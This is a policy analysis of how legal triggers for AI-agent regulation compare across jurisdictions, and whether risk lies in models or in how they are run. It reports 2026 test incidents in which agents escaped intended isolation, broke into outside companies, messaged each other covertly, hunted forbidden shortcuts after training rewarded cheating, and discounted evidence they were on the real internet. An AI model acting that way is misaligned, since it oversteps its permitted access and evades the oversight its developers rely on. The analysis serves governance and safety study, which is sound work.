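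A general AI law was still in preparation, and the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on it, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The Opinions are best read as a policy document that sets out what regulators should develop, including mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, and perhaps a platform for registering agents' identities.

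China can already take binding action against a company that makes agents. China Policy reports that about two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, a general-purpose agent company, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. But that decision depended on who was buying the company, not on how anyone ran its agents.

### How the EU AI Act covers agents

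The AI Act does not define "AI agent", but the European Commission says in its FAQ that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover agents. The same rules therefore apply to an agent as to any other system with the same model and use. For example, if an agent is meant to deal with people, they should know that it is AI. An agent also needs human oversight if its use puts it in a high-risk category, regardless of how autonomous it is, though its autonomy affects how an organisation meets that requirement.

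Autonomy comes closest to being a trigger in the Commission's power to designate individual models as carrying systemic risk. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with "high impact capabilities", taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII.

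In that annex, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the phrase "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to" belongs to a longer item on benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. Autonomy therefore counts there as part of the evidence about what a model can do. The Act's explanatory text, in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, is looser and lists autonomy and tools alongside the number of users and the training data as parts of an overall assessment.

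The Commission says in its published answers that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Either could well decide a close case, but autonomy would count only as evidence for the finding of equivalence, so a weak model would not qualify just because it had been left running for a month.

The phrase "the tools it has access to" is also unclear when applied to a model on its own, because the people who build a system around the model choose most of its tools. The kitchen-equipment firm's decision to connect a model to its bank account reveals little about the model. If thousands of firms did the same, the Commission could reasonably consider the combined impact, but the duties would still fall on the model's developer.

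Once a model has the systemic-risk label, its developer has to consider how people may run it. The EU's Code of Practice sets out ways to meet the Act's risk-management duties, and the Commission says the Code has signatories consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. A trigger based on capability can therefore lead to duties about operation. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating their safety and security.

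### The dispute over models still in testing

The limits of the Act became a public issue in September 2026, after several companies disclosed that models had left test environments and entered real computer systems. A Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement.

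Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, apply to models still in testing. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, with rules organised around "placing on the market" and "putting into service". An unreleased model may meet neither condition, even if it has already broken into another company's computers.

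The Commission and its critics could both be right, because a duty to assess risk can begin during training even if some penalties make sense only for a released product. For instance, the AI Office can order a company to recall a model from the EU market, but the company has nothing to recall if nobody outside it can use the model.

Soares also reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a testing incident in May. This suggests that the Commission believes the reporting duty applies to such incidents. It shows that a duty can exist in law for months before anyone enforces it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but wants the AI Office to have more money, expertise and political support.

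Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warns that if regulators restrict one model, the developer can say it has shut that model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators make clear which safeguards they could demand, possibly including limits on internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Such a limit would restrict how the developer runs its models, but the model's capability would still trigger it.

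### Federal measures in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that the order told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, under which frontier developers would work with the government before releasing a model. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) reports that government access could last up to 30 days.

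The framework is based on capability. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency would administer. Autonomy is among the reasons for the order, since the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) warns of models that can carry out complex cyber operations "with minimal human input". But that warning is about what a model could do if allowed, so a developer would not avoid the framework by promising to keep a person in charge.

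The order's instructions on prosecutions mention agents explicitly. The Attorney General must prioritize enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who employ agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. These instructions create no new offence. The trigger is the unlawful act, and the use of an agent affects only the case's priority.

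Federal work on standards deals more directly with how organisations run agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST sought comments on agent security and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation. Identity and authorisation matter when the kitchen-equipment firm's agent logs in to the bank, because the bank needs to know whether it is dealing with the owner or the agent, and how much the agent may spend.

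Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* notes that NIST's work on agent standards is not binding regulation, but that such frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and buyers ask for. A bank might therefore require an agent to identify itself under a NIST standard long before any law requires it.

### California's attempt to define agentic AI

The clearest attempt to put an operational test into American law was a California bill, SB 1106. It would have defined "agentic artificial intelligence" and required the Office of Emergency Services to cover it in recommendations on threats to critical infrastructure. The Department of Technology would have had to include it in an annual inventory of the state's systems. The bill would have placed no new duties on private companies.

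The inventory under existing law covers only "high-risk" automated decision systems, meaning those that help make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions on housing or credit. Whether a system is listed therefore depends on how it is used. SB 1106 would have added every agentic system that a state agency used, developed or bought, whatever its task or model, including one that only ordered stationery.

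Legislators had trouble with the definition. The June version covered only "stochastic" AI, whose outputs involve chance, and only systems that could do all three of these things: pursue multistep or abstract goals by dividing or delegating tasks, carry out actions, and get outside their own network or command environment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, called this "neither simple nor broad". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that officials would have to establish how stochastic a system was before applying the law. It also pointed out that an agent could use outside services and act by itself but still fall outside the definition because it lacked the third ability.

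The committee argued that a lasting definition should describe what a system does and leave out its technical design. It had reason to be careful because other laws tend to borrow such definitions. California's definition of "artificial intelligence" took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 sections of the state's legal codes 18 months later.

The amended text of 2 July, in GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), dropped the word "stochastic". It covered systems that can break multistep or abstract goals into tasks on their own, adjust their behaviour based on results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and act in the world, for example by running code or making purchases. It excluded systems that only respond to direct prompts and lack access to outside networks or a command line.

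The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly committee 12 to 0. On 13 August, however, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee held it back, which usually ends a bill's chances that late in the session.

### Which texts contain an operation-based trigger

Suppose the owner of the kitchen-equipment firm removes the approval step before payments but keeps the same model, tools and invoices. This change could affect what the firm has to do under a rule triggered by how the system is run, but not under one that only mentions autonomy.

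| Text | What brings a system within it | What follows | Legal force | Effect of removing the approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | An organisation deploys an agent | Risk assessment, limits on access, human accountability | Voluntary | The firm should reassess the risk and add other controls |
| Five Eyes advisory | An organisation builds or uses an agent | Low-risk tasks only, narrow permissions, human control points | Advisory | The firm would probably be going against the advice |
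| China's Opinions | The system has the five abilities; its sector and impact set the tier | Filings, tests and recalls in sensitive sectors; self-assessment elsewhere | Policy document | Depends on which decisions regulators say need authorisation |
| EU AI Act | The model's capabilities, or the system's use | Risk management for developers; extra duties for listed uses | Binding | None, since paying invoices is not a high-risk use |
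| US executive order | The model's cyber capabilities | Government access before release | Voluntary for developers | None |
| California's SB 1106 | The system can pursue goals and act without waiting for consent | Inventory and threat analysis by the state | Would have bound state bodies | None for a private firm |

Only Singapore's framework and the Five Eyes advisory clearly respond to the change, and neither imposes a legal duty. The EU's law is binding, but it treats autonomy as evidence of a model's capabilities or as something for developers to manage. The American order mentions autonomy only as part of the danger. China's three classes of decision could become a binding trigger if regulators turned them into rules. That trigger would be partly action-based, because it would depend on both the type of decision and whether the user had authorised it.

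SB 1106 came closest to a binding trigger based on operation, since it would have created a legal duty and its definition did not depend on the model or its use. It is harder to classify, though, because it covered systems that *can* act without waiting for consent. An agent with an optional approval step might count even if the state office that bought it never turned the step off. China's definition raises the same question because it refers to systems "capable of" autonomous action. Such definitions depend on how a company builds a product, so they would treat cautious and careless users alike.

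Judging a product by its specifications makes enforcement easier, because an official can read them more easily than watch how thousands of offices use the product. An office also could not avoid the duty by switching approval on for the day of an inspection. The drawback is more false alarms, which matter little when the duty is an entry in an inventory but much more when it is an outside audit.

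Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Pennsylvania State University, compared thirteen instruments that bear on AI agents. Only two are binding legislation, the EU's AI Act and a Japanese law on promoting AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary of the study, *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). The instruments share words such as "autonomy" and "oversight", but Backer finds they serve different purposes: fundamental rights in the EU, market integrity in Singapore, cybersecurity for the Five Eyes, and state-led modernisation in China.

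These purposes would lead regulators to different ideas of a dangerous agent. A cybersecurity agency might worry most about the firm's agent if it held the bank account password, because an attacker could steal the password even if the owner approved every payment. A fundamental rights regulator would have little interest in that agent until the firm used it to screen job applicants. Backer also suggests that the operative texts may differ less than the rhetoric around them, so the disagreement could narrow once governments have to draft enforceable rules.

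## Whether the danger lies in the model or in how it is run

Governments that agreed on a text would still have to decide whether the danger comes mainly from the model or from how people run it. The obvious test is to change one and keep the other fixed. Researchers have done this to measure ability and, more recently, safety. In 2026 a series of accidents during company tests added messier evidence.

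### Improvements that do not come from the model

Capability-based triggers assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that this assumption is becoming less true. They define a *non-model gain* as an improvement in ability that comes from neither a model's initial training nor the standard refinement after it. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has to comply with model-based laws, and the other two work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

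| Gain | What somebody adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | More computation at the time of use | A Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini |
| Systems | Tools, instructions, or several agents working together | Big Sleep, a Google system with a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown software flaw |
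| Asset | Restricted knowledge, data or equipment | A government connects a model to its secret records of software flaws |
| Embodiment | Sensors and machines | A model acts as the "brain" of a general-purpose robot |
| Continual learning | Knowledge that the model absorbs while in use | A safe model drifts into unsafe behaviour as users feed it new material |
| Diffusion | Many copies that interact | Agents in financial markets react to one another until a small problem snowballs |

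The last three rows mostly concern the future. Today's language models, for example, largely stay fixed after release, because learning new tasks tends to erase old skills.

Some of the gains require few resources for their size. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent tests by using roughly twice as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They use it to suggest how much a government's secret data might improve performance, but accept that secrecy makes the real gain very hard to estimate.

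A developer that tests a model before release can't foresee everything its customers will do with it. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for hacking. Once someone has worked out such a design, others can copy it freely, whereas a company can keep its model to itself. But most products built on frontier models add no dangerous ability, so a regulator would have to find the few that do.

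This is good evidence against relying on training compute alone, but weaker evidence for an operation-based trigger. Someone can put the same hard question to a chatbot a thousand times, keep the best answer and get a large inference gain without meeting any of the four operating conditions. Conversely, when the kitchen-equipment firm gives its agent the bank login, the agent becomes more dangerous, although it reads invoices no better than before. A law that followed this evidence closely would test whole systems instead of bare models, but it would still be based on capability.

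### Whether the model sets the ceiling

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, which is that the model may still limit what any scaffold can achieve, since Big Sleep and other well-known agent systems ran on models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can gain dangerous abilities, even if the greatest abilities remain limited to frontier models.

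Both points can be right. Suppose, on a made-up scale, that an attack requires an ability of 100, the best closed model has 90, a free open-weight model has 70, and a good scaffold adds 20. With the scaffold, only the closed model passes 100, so a regulator can concentrate on one company. Two years later the free model has improved to 85. With the same scaffold it reaches 105, and anyone who downloads it can attempt the attack. Both models need the scaffold to carry out the attack, but the scaffold is only enough for a model with an ability of at least 80.

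The example assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. Goemans and colleagues think that simple tools help strong models less than weak ones, while complex arrangements of agents can help strong models more. If so, nobody can divide the danger into a share from the model and a share from how it is run, because the effect of each depends on the other.

One proposal would keep rules about models and add others. Developers would test what an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could get out of a model, instead of trying to find its absolute limit. A firm whose product is much more capable than the model inside it would do some of the testing that developers do now. Rules for agents could cover access limits, unique identifiers and how agents communicate.

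### When extra computation becomes part of the model

The boundary between a model and its operation also changes. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes the inference compute a company uses to answer its customers from the inference compute it uses to train the next model.

If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can produce only 1% as many answers. Part of the system's ability then depends on the operator's budget, which is a reason to look at how people run it. A thief who wanted to sell a stolen model's services would gain less, because they would still have to pay for all that computation. But someone who wanted only a few answers about a weapon could afford them, and would have more models to choose from.

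During training, a developer can use the extra computation to produce better examples and then teach them to a new model. Ord's illustration is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Training repeated two steps:

1. The current model played 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, it searched through many possible continuations, which took thousands of calls to the model.
2. A new version of the model trained to predict the moves that this search had chosen, so that it could play nearly as well without searching.

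After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with the search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without the search, it still rated 3,055, which is professional level. Much of the ability that had once depended on running the model with a compute-heavy search was now in the model itself. Osogami gave a similar reason for not relying on the amount of inference compute.

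Ord was unsure whether this would work for language models and had not seen a laboratory succeed with it as of October 2025. If it does, a developer's best model could improve greatly before anyone outside the company knows. The additional computation would count towards the EU's threshold, but Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once the developer places the model on the EU market. Ord would keep compute thresholds because the most capable models will probably still use the most training compute, and these models also benefit from extra inference.

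### The same model, alone and in a team

Capability matters, but a system can also become less safe without becoming more capable. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this with five Claude models, giving the same job to one agent and then to a team of agents that all used the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the result on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000, which is impossible. Even perfect software that treated 27 of the 28 patients and nobody else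 would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents had to choose between safety and money. The team had a manager, which split the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, which could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 or 17 more patients in the test group. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

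The order reversed on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A regulator who knew how each model behaved alone could not have predicted how a team of them would behave, and a team that did well on one task did not necessarily do well on the next.

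The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished software. When they found that it would miss patients, they more often ignored the problem or treated it as another agent's job. Across the models, the single agent scored about 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. The difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker for the news task, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

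Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single agent's level.

The study shows that changing how agents are arranged can change how safe the result is, even when the model stays the same. But the size of the effect also depends heavily on the model, ranging from 1 point to 59. A trigger based on the four operating conditions would have treated the two arrangements alike, because the single agent and the team both used their tools without human approval. To tell them apart, a law would need to take into account the number of agents and who is responsible for the whole, as Liu and colleagues' scheme partly does by scoring whether an agent controls others.

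Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They chose tasks that forced a trade-off between safety and cost, so the results do not show how often teams cause harm in ordinary work. A team that missed more patients also saved more money, which was part of what it had been instructed to do.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in that study all had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) looked at agents that each serve a different person but share something scarce. It compared a single coordinator acting for everybody with a team in which each person had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings, and the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family.

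Three of the settings can be compared on a similar scale. The figures for the computing budget and the code queue are shares of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. Agents in the teams could exchange messages.

| What the agents shared | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
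|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A full clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator met one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did. Some of those requests were about safety, such as eating early because of a medicine.

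Larger teams of agents often did less. When the group sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the group-booking setting, the agent that finalised the order often did so before the request had reached it. Of Opus 5's failed attempts, 73% succeeded when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when they were run again without that block.

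The same study also contains evidence that the danger lies in the model. In the computing-budget setting, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without their agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. All the agents ran under the same arrangement, so the difference came from the models.

Better instructions could more than make up for the team's disadvantage. In the clinic, adding a rule against putting off urgent patients and two other instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above its coordinator. The model and the number of agents did not change. A trigger based only on the number of agents would treat the badly instructed team and the well-instructed one the same way.

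Most of these results measure how well a group performed, which is only loosely related to danger. A missed clinic appointment can harm someone, but a delayed code change usually won't. Paliskara and colleagues also used Claude models to judge whether an agent had asked for consent, and did not check those judgements against human ones.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In every case, agents were using tools without anyone approving each step, which suggests that the danger lay in how the models were run. The companies' own accounts are more divided on this point.

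OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and also entered parts of OpenAI's own research network. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages and divided up the work. They were partly looking for answers to test questions that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

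OpenAI blames both the model and its operation. Training had rewarded some cheating, so the model was more inclined to look for forbidden shortcuts. The test also lacked the protections in customers' versions and the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Anthropic's accounts changed as it learned more. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, after the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access. The models used basic techniques to enter the systems of three organisations. Anthropic concluded that this was closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

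In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised that view. It now thinks the models were too willing to risk harm to finish the task and explained away clear evidence that they were on the real internet. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers replayed parts of that run with clearer evidence that the network was real, the model generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic nevertheless believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned.

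Google's three incidents took place in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google confirmed them in September and that the same outside testing firm, Irregular, ran the exercise. Gemini had internet access by accident, and the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. OpenAI says that models went beyond the permitted scope 19 times in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Two cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

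Model capability seems to have mattered more in the OpenAI incident than in those at Anthropic and Google, which affects the choice of legal trigger. At Anthropic and Google, the models already had internet access and used ordinary methods. Proper isolation would probably have prevented the damage, and a less capable model with the same access might have done similar harm. OpenAI had blocked internet access, but its agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. Their capability defeated one of the operating conditions, so a regulator who looked only at the intended set-up would have wrongly recorded that they had no internet access.

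Two later experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time. OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise its surroundings, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic kept the scenario fixed and changed the model. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30%.

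By these figures, changing how the model was run reduced the danger far more than changing the model itself, which cut it by a factor of about 2.7. But the tests, models and definitions of harm all differ, and OpenAI's figure is a maximum reduction, not a typical one. Anthropic's comparison also used models of broadly similar ability, since its purpose was to compare their behavior. A much weaker model might have scored near zero because it could not carry out the attack at all.

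### Duties that begin too late

All of these incidents happened in tests, before or outside any public release, so a law whose duties began when a company put an agent on the market would not have covered any of them. OpenAI's agents were already leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet during training in May, two months before the intrusion.

Internal use raises the same difficulty, as with the research agent in the earlier comparison. Theft and open release are harder cases because the duties that help, such as protecting or testing the model, must apply before anyone else runs it.

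Supporters of operation-based triggers can answer that a model in a test is running, and that lawmakers could define it that way. The Anthropic runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, with tools and without human approval, so they would meet at least two of the four conditions. Under this definition, a duty to isolate and monitor agents would have applied to OpenAI in May, whether or not the company planned to release the model.

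This reply deals with testing and internal use, but not with theft or open release. It would also cover many people who pose little danger, such as a student who leaves a small agent running overnight. It also needs to specify who is running a test. According to Sabin's source, the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had a different idea of how the tests should work. If the law had placed a duty on "the operator", each could have assumed that the duty fell to the other.

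OpenAI's new internal rule avoids some of this by combining triggers based on a model's capability and how it is used. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI must monitor its written reasoning during all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools. For the more capable Astra-class models, the requirement covers every use with tools. Such a rule would not cover the student's small agent or a frontier model that only answers questions.

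### What the laws say about internal use

California's SB 53 shows that a capability-based law can also regulate how a company uses its models internally. The law defines large developers by training compute and revenue. Their safety frameworks must address catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

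The law's incident-reporting rules are narrower. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the July intrusion, which injured nobody, met that description.

The EU's AI Act is less clear. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Its explanatory text would also exempt a model that a developer uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A test that reaches a real company by accident does not fit neatly into either exemption.

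Ord's reading follows from this wording, but Soares reported that, for the Commission, a developer's duties begin with the main training run. The difference matters most for a model like OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never intended to sell.

### What incident records would have to contain

Counting incidents alone cannot show whether the model or the way it is run caused them, because companies tend to test their strongest models with the most freedom. The invented figures below give incidents per million runs under three explanations.

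| Explanation | Weak model, narrow access | Weak model, wide access | Strong model, narrow access | Strong model, wide access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model matters most | 2 | 3 | 40 | 50 |
| The operation matters most | 2 | 40 | 3 | 50 |
| Only the combination matters | 2 | 3 | 3 | 50 |

The first and last columns are identical in every row, so an investigator who knew only that strong models with wide access cause many incidents, and that weak models with narrow access cause few, could not choose between the explanations. The investigator would also need the results for the two middle columns. Results matching the first row would favour a capability-based trigger, and results matching the second would favour an operation-based one. Results matching the third would favour a duty that applies only when a strong model has wide access.

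To fill in such a table, companies would have to report the runs in which nothing went wrong as well as the incidents. Anthropic's July review comes close. It found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about 4 in every 100,000. But four of the six attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they are hardly independent, and a single rate does not separate models or levels of access. Each record would need the model's version and tested abilities, the tools it could reach, its safeguards, how long it ran and whether a person was watching. It would also need to distinguish the access the company intended from the access the agent actually had, since the two differed in all three companies' incidents.

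Records of near misses would be just as useful. Some of OpenAI's agents found the shared messages and declined to join in, and one of Anthropic's models ended its attack when it realised the target was real. When Anthropic replayed that run, the model usually continued the attack. It may have stopped the first time by chance, so one record of a model stopping is weak evidence that the model is safe.

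Investigators could fill the middle columns more easily by replaying recorded incidents than by waiting for more accidents. They could take the start of an incident and continue it with weaker models, then with the original model under tighter limits, running each version many times. But replays may not show what a model would do in a real deployment. In Anthropic's replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

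## Whether persistence and autonomy can be measured

Anyone who compiles such incident records has to measure how long an agent ran and how closely a person watched it. An operation-based law would need the same measurements before any incident, because a firm has to know when its duties begin. Five metrics are plausible.

| Measure | Who can observe it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended running time | The deployer; the model's developer mostly in its own products | How fast the agent works, and what it does |
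| Actions between human approvals | Whoever runs the scaffold | Whether the approver read the request |
| Share of actions auto-approved | Whoever runs the product that contains the approval setting | People who watch the agent without approving each step |
| Breadth and reversibility of tool access | The deployer, and partly the companies that supply the tools | Access that the agent gains by accident or by breaking in |
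| Memory kept across sessions | Whoever stores the agent's data | Notes that the agent leaves in files or emails |

### Unattended running time

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company could follow whole sessions. For agents that customers had built on its models, it could analyse only single *tool calls*, which are requests by the model to use a tool, for example to open a file. It took a random sample of 998,481 of these calls.

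Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from the moment Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question, or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, had risen past 45 minutes by early January 2026.

The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of users doubled by mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If so, the figure could have fallen without any existing user giving the agent less freedom on a given job. The figure describes many users together, but a legal duty has to apply to a particular deployment.

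Running time also depends on how fast a system works. Anthropic sells a fast mode that makes one of its models produce output 2.5 times as quickly, and sub-agents can do several parts of a job at once. Both shorten turns without giving a person more control.

A bigger problem is that turn length hardly measures persistence. Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm's agent starts every five minutes, checks the inbox for ten seconds and stops. Its 288 daily turns total only 48 minutes, yet it may have been operating this way for a year. A law based on persistence would have to count the days since somebody switched the agent on.

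A rule based on running time would also have to define when the timing stops. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses activity data from Claude Code, defines a turn as a run of consecutive interactions "bounded by human input". If an agent finishes at 1 a.m. and its owner replies at 8 a.m., this wording leaves it unclear whether the seven idle hours count.

Newer data cover more people but do not settle these questions. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026, reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure measures how much people use the agent but not how closely they supervise it, since someone who reads every line it writes could reach 20 hours as easily as someone who leaves it alone.

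### Approvals and interruptions

Approvals are easy to count, because the scaffold must stop and wait for each one. The number of actions between approvals is close to what Osogami would limit. Anthropic's nearest figure is for its own staff, whose average interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Fewer interventions could mean that people had stopped paying attention, but Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled over the same months.

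Experienced Claude Code users use full auto-approval more often than new users, and they also interrupt Claude more often. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong. Some of the difference in auto-approval may arise because new users have not yet changed the default setting.

Among customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude made these classifications too. Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand and found that Claude's "no human involvement" labels were nearly always right, but that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The true shares are probably lower as a result.

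Anthropic concludes from these findings that it is too early for lawmakers to prescribe particular forms of oversight. It argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. It also recommends that developers monitor agents after release, train models to recognise their own uncertainty, and give users simple ways to redirect an agent.

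Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial reason to dislike mandatory approvals, though its figures on interruptions do support the argument. However, no software measures whether somebody is "in a position to intervene". An inspector could confirm that an off-switch exists and that a named employee knows how to use it, but at 3 a.m. that employee is probably asleep and unable to intervene.

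### Tool access and memory

An inspector can read an agent's list of tools before the agent starts. But the number of tools is a poor measure of danger, because forty tools that look up the weather are less dangerous than one bank login. The usual tests of tool use don't help much either. Lassiter and Bent describe one, the Tool Dexterity Index, that gives an agent one point for the best use of a tool and subtracts one point for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool. The index measures skill, but a regulator would want to know what damage the tools could do.

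In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The percentage is low partly because the sample counted calls rather than deployments. If an agent edits 999 files and then makes one irreversible payment on every job, only 0.1% of its calls are irreversible, even though every job includes one. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones.

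In the same sample, the level of autonomy was sometimes very different from the level of risk. Anthropic had Claude score both from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions.

| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks on the health of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

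A trigger based on autonomy alone would cover the routine checks long before the medical records. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, so their order matters more than the exact numbers.

Even memory, which should be the simplest of the five to establish, can be hard to establish because an agent can leave itself a note almost anywhere, including a file, a calendar entry or a draft email. A programming agent that reads the code it wrote yesterday is using a kind of memory even if the firm has switched the memory feature off. The temporal coherence category in Lassiter and Bent's survey concerns whether a system stays consistent across its memory, context and intent. Two firms could store the same notes and get different results on such a test because one had the better model.

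### Why METR's time horizon measures something else

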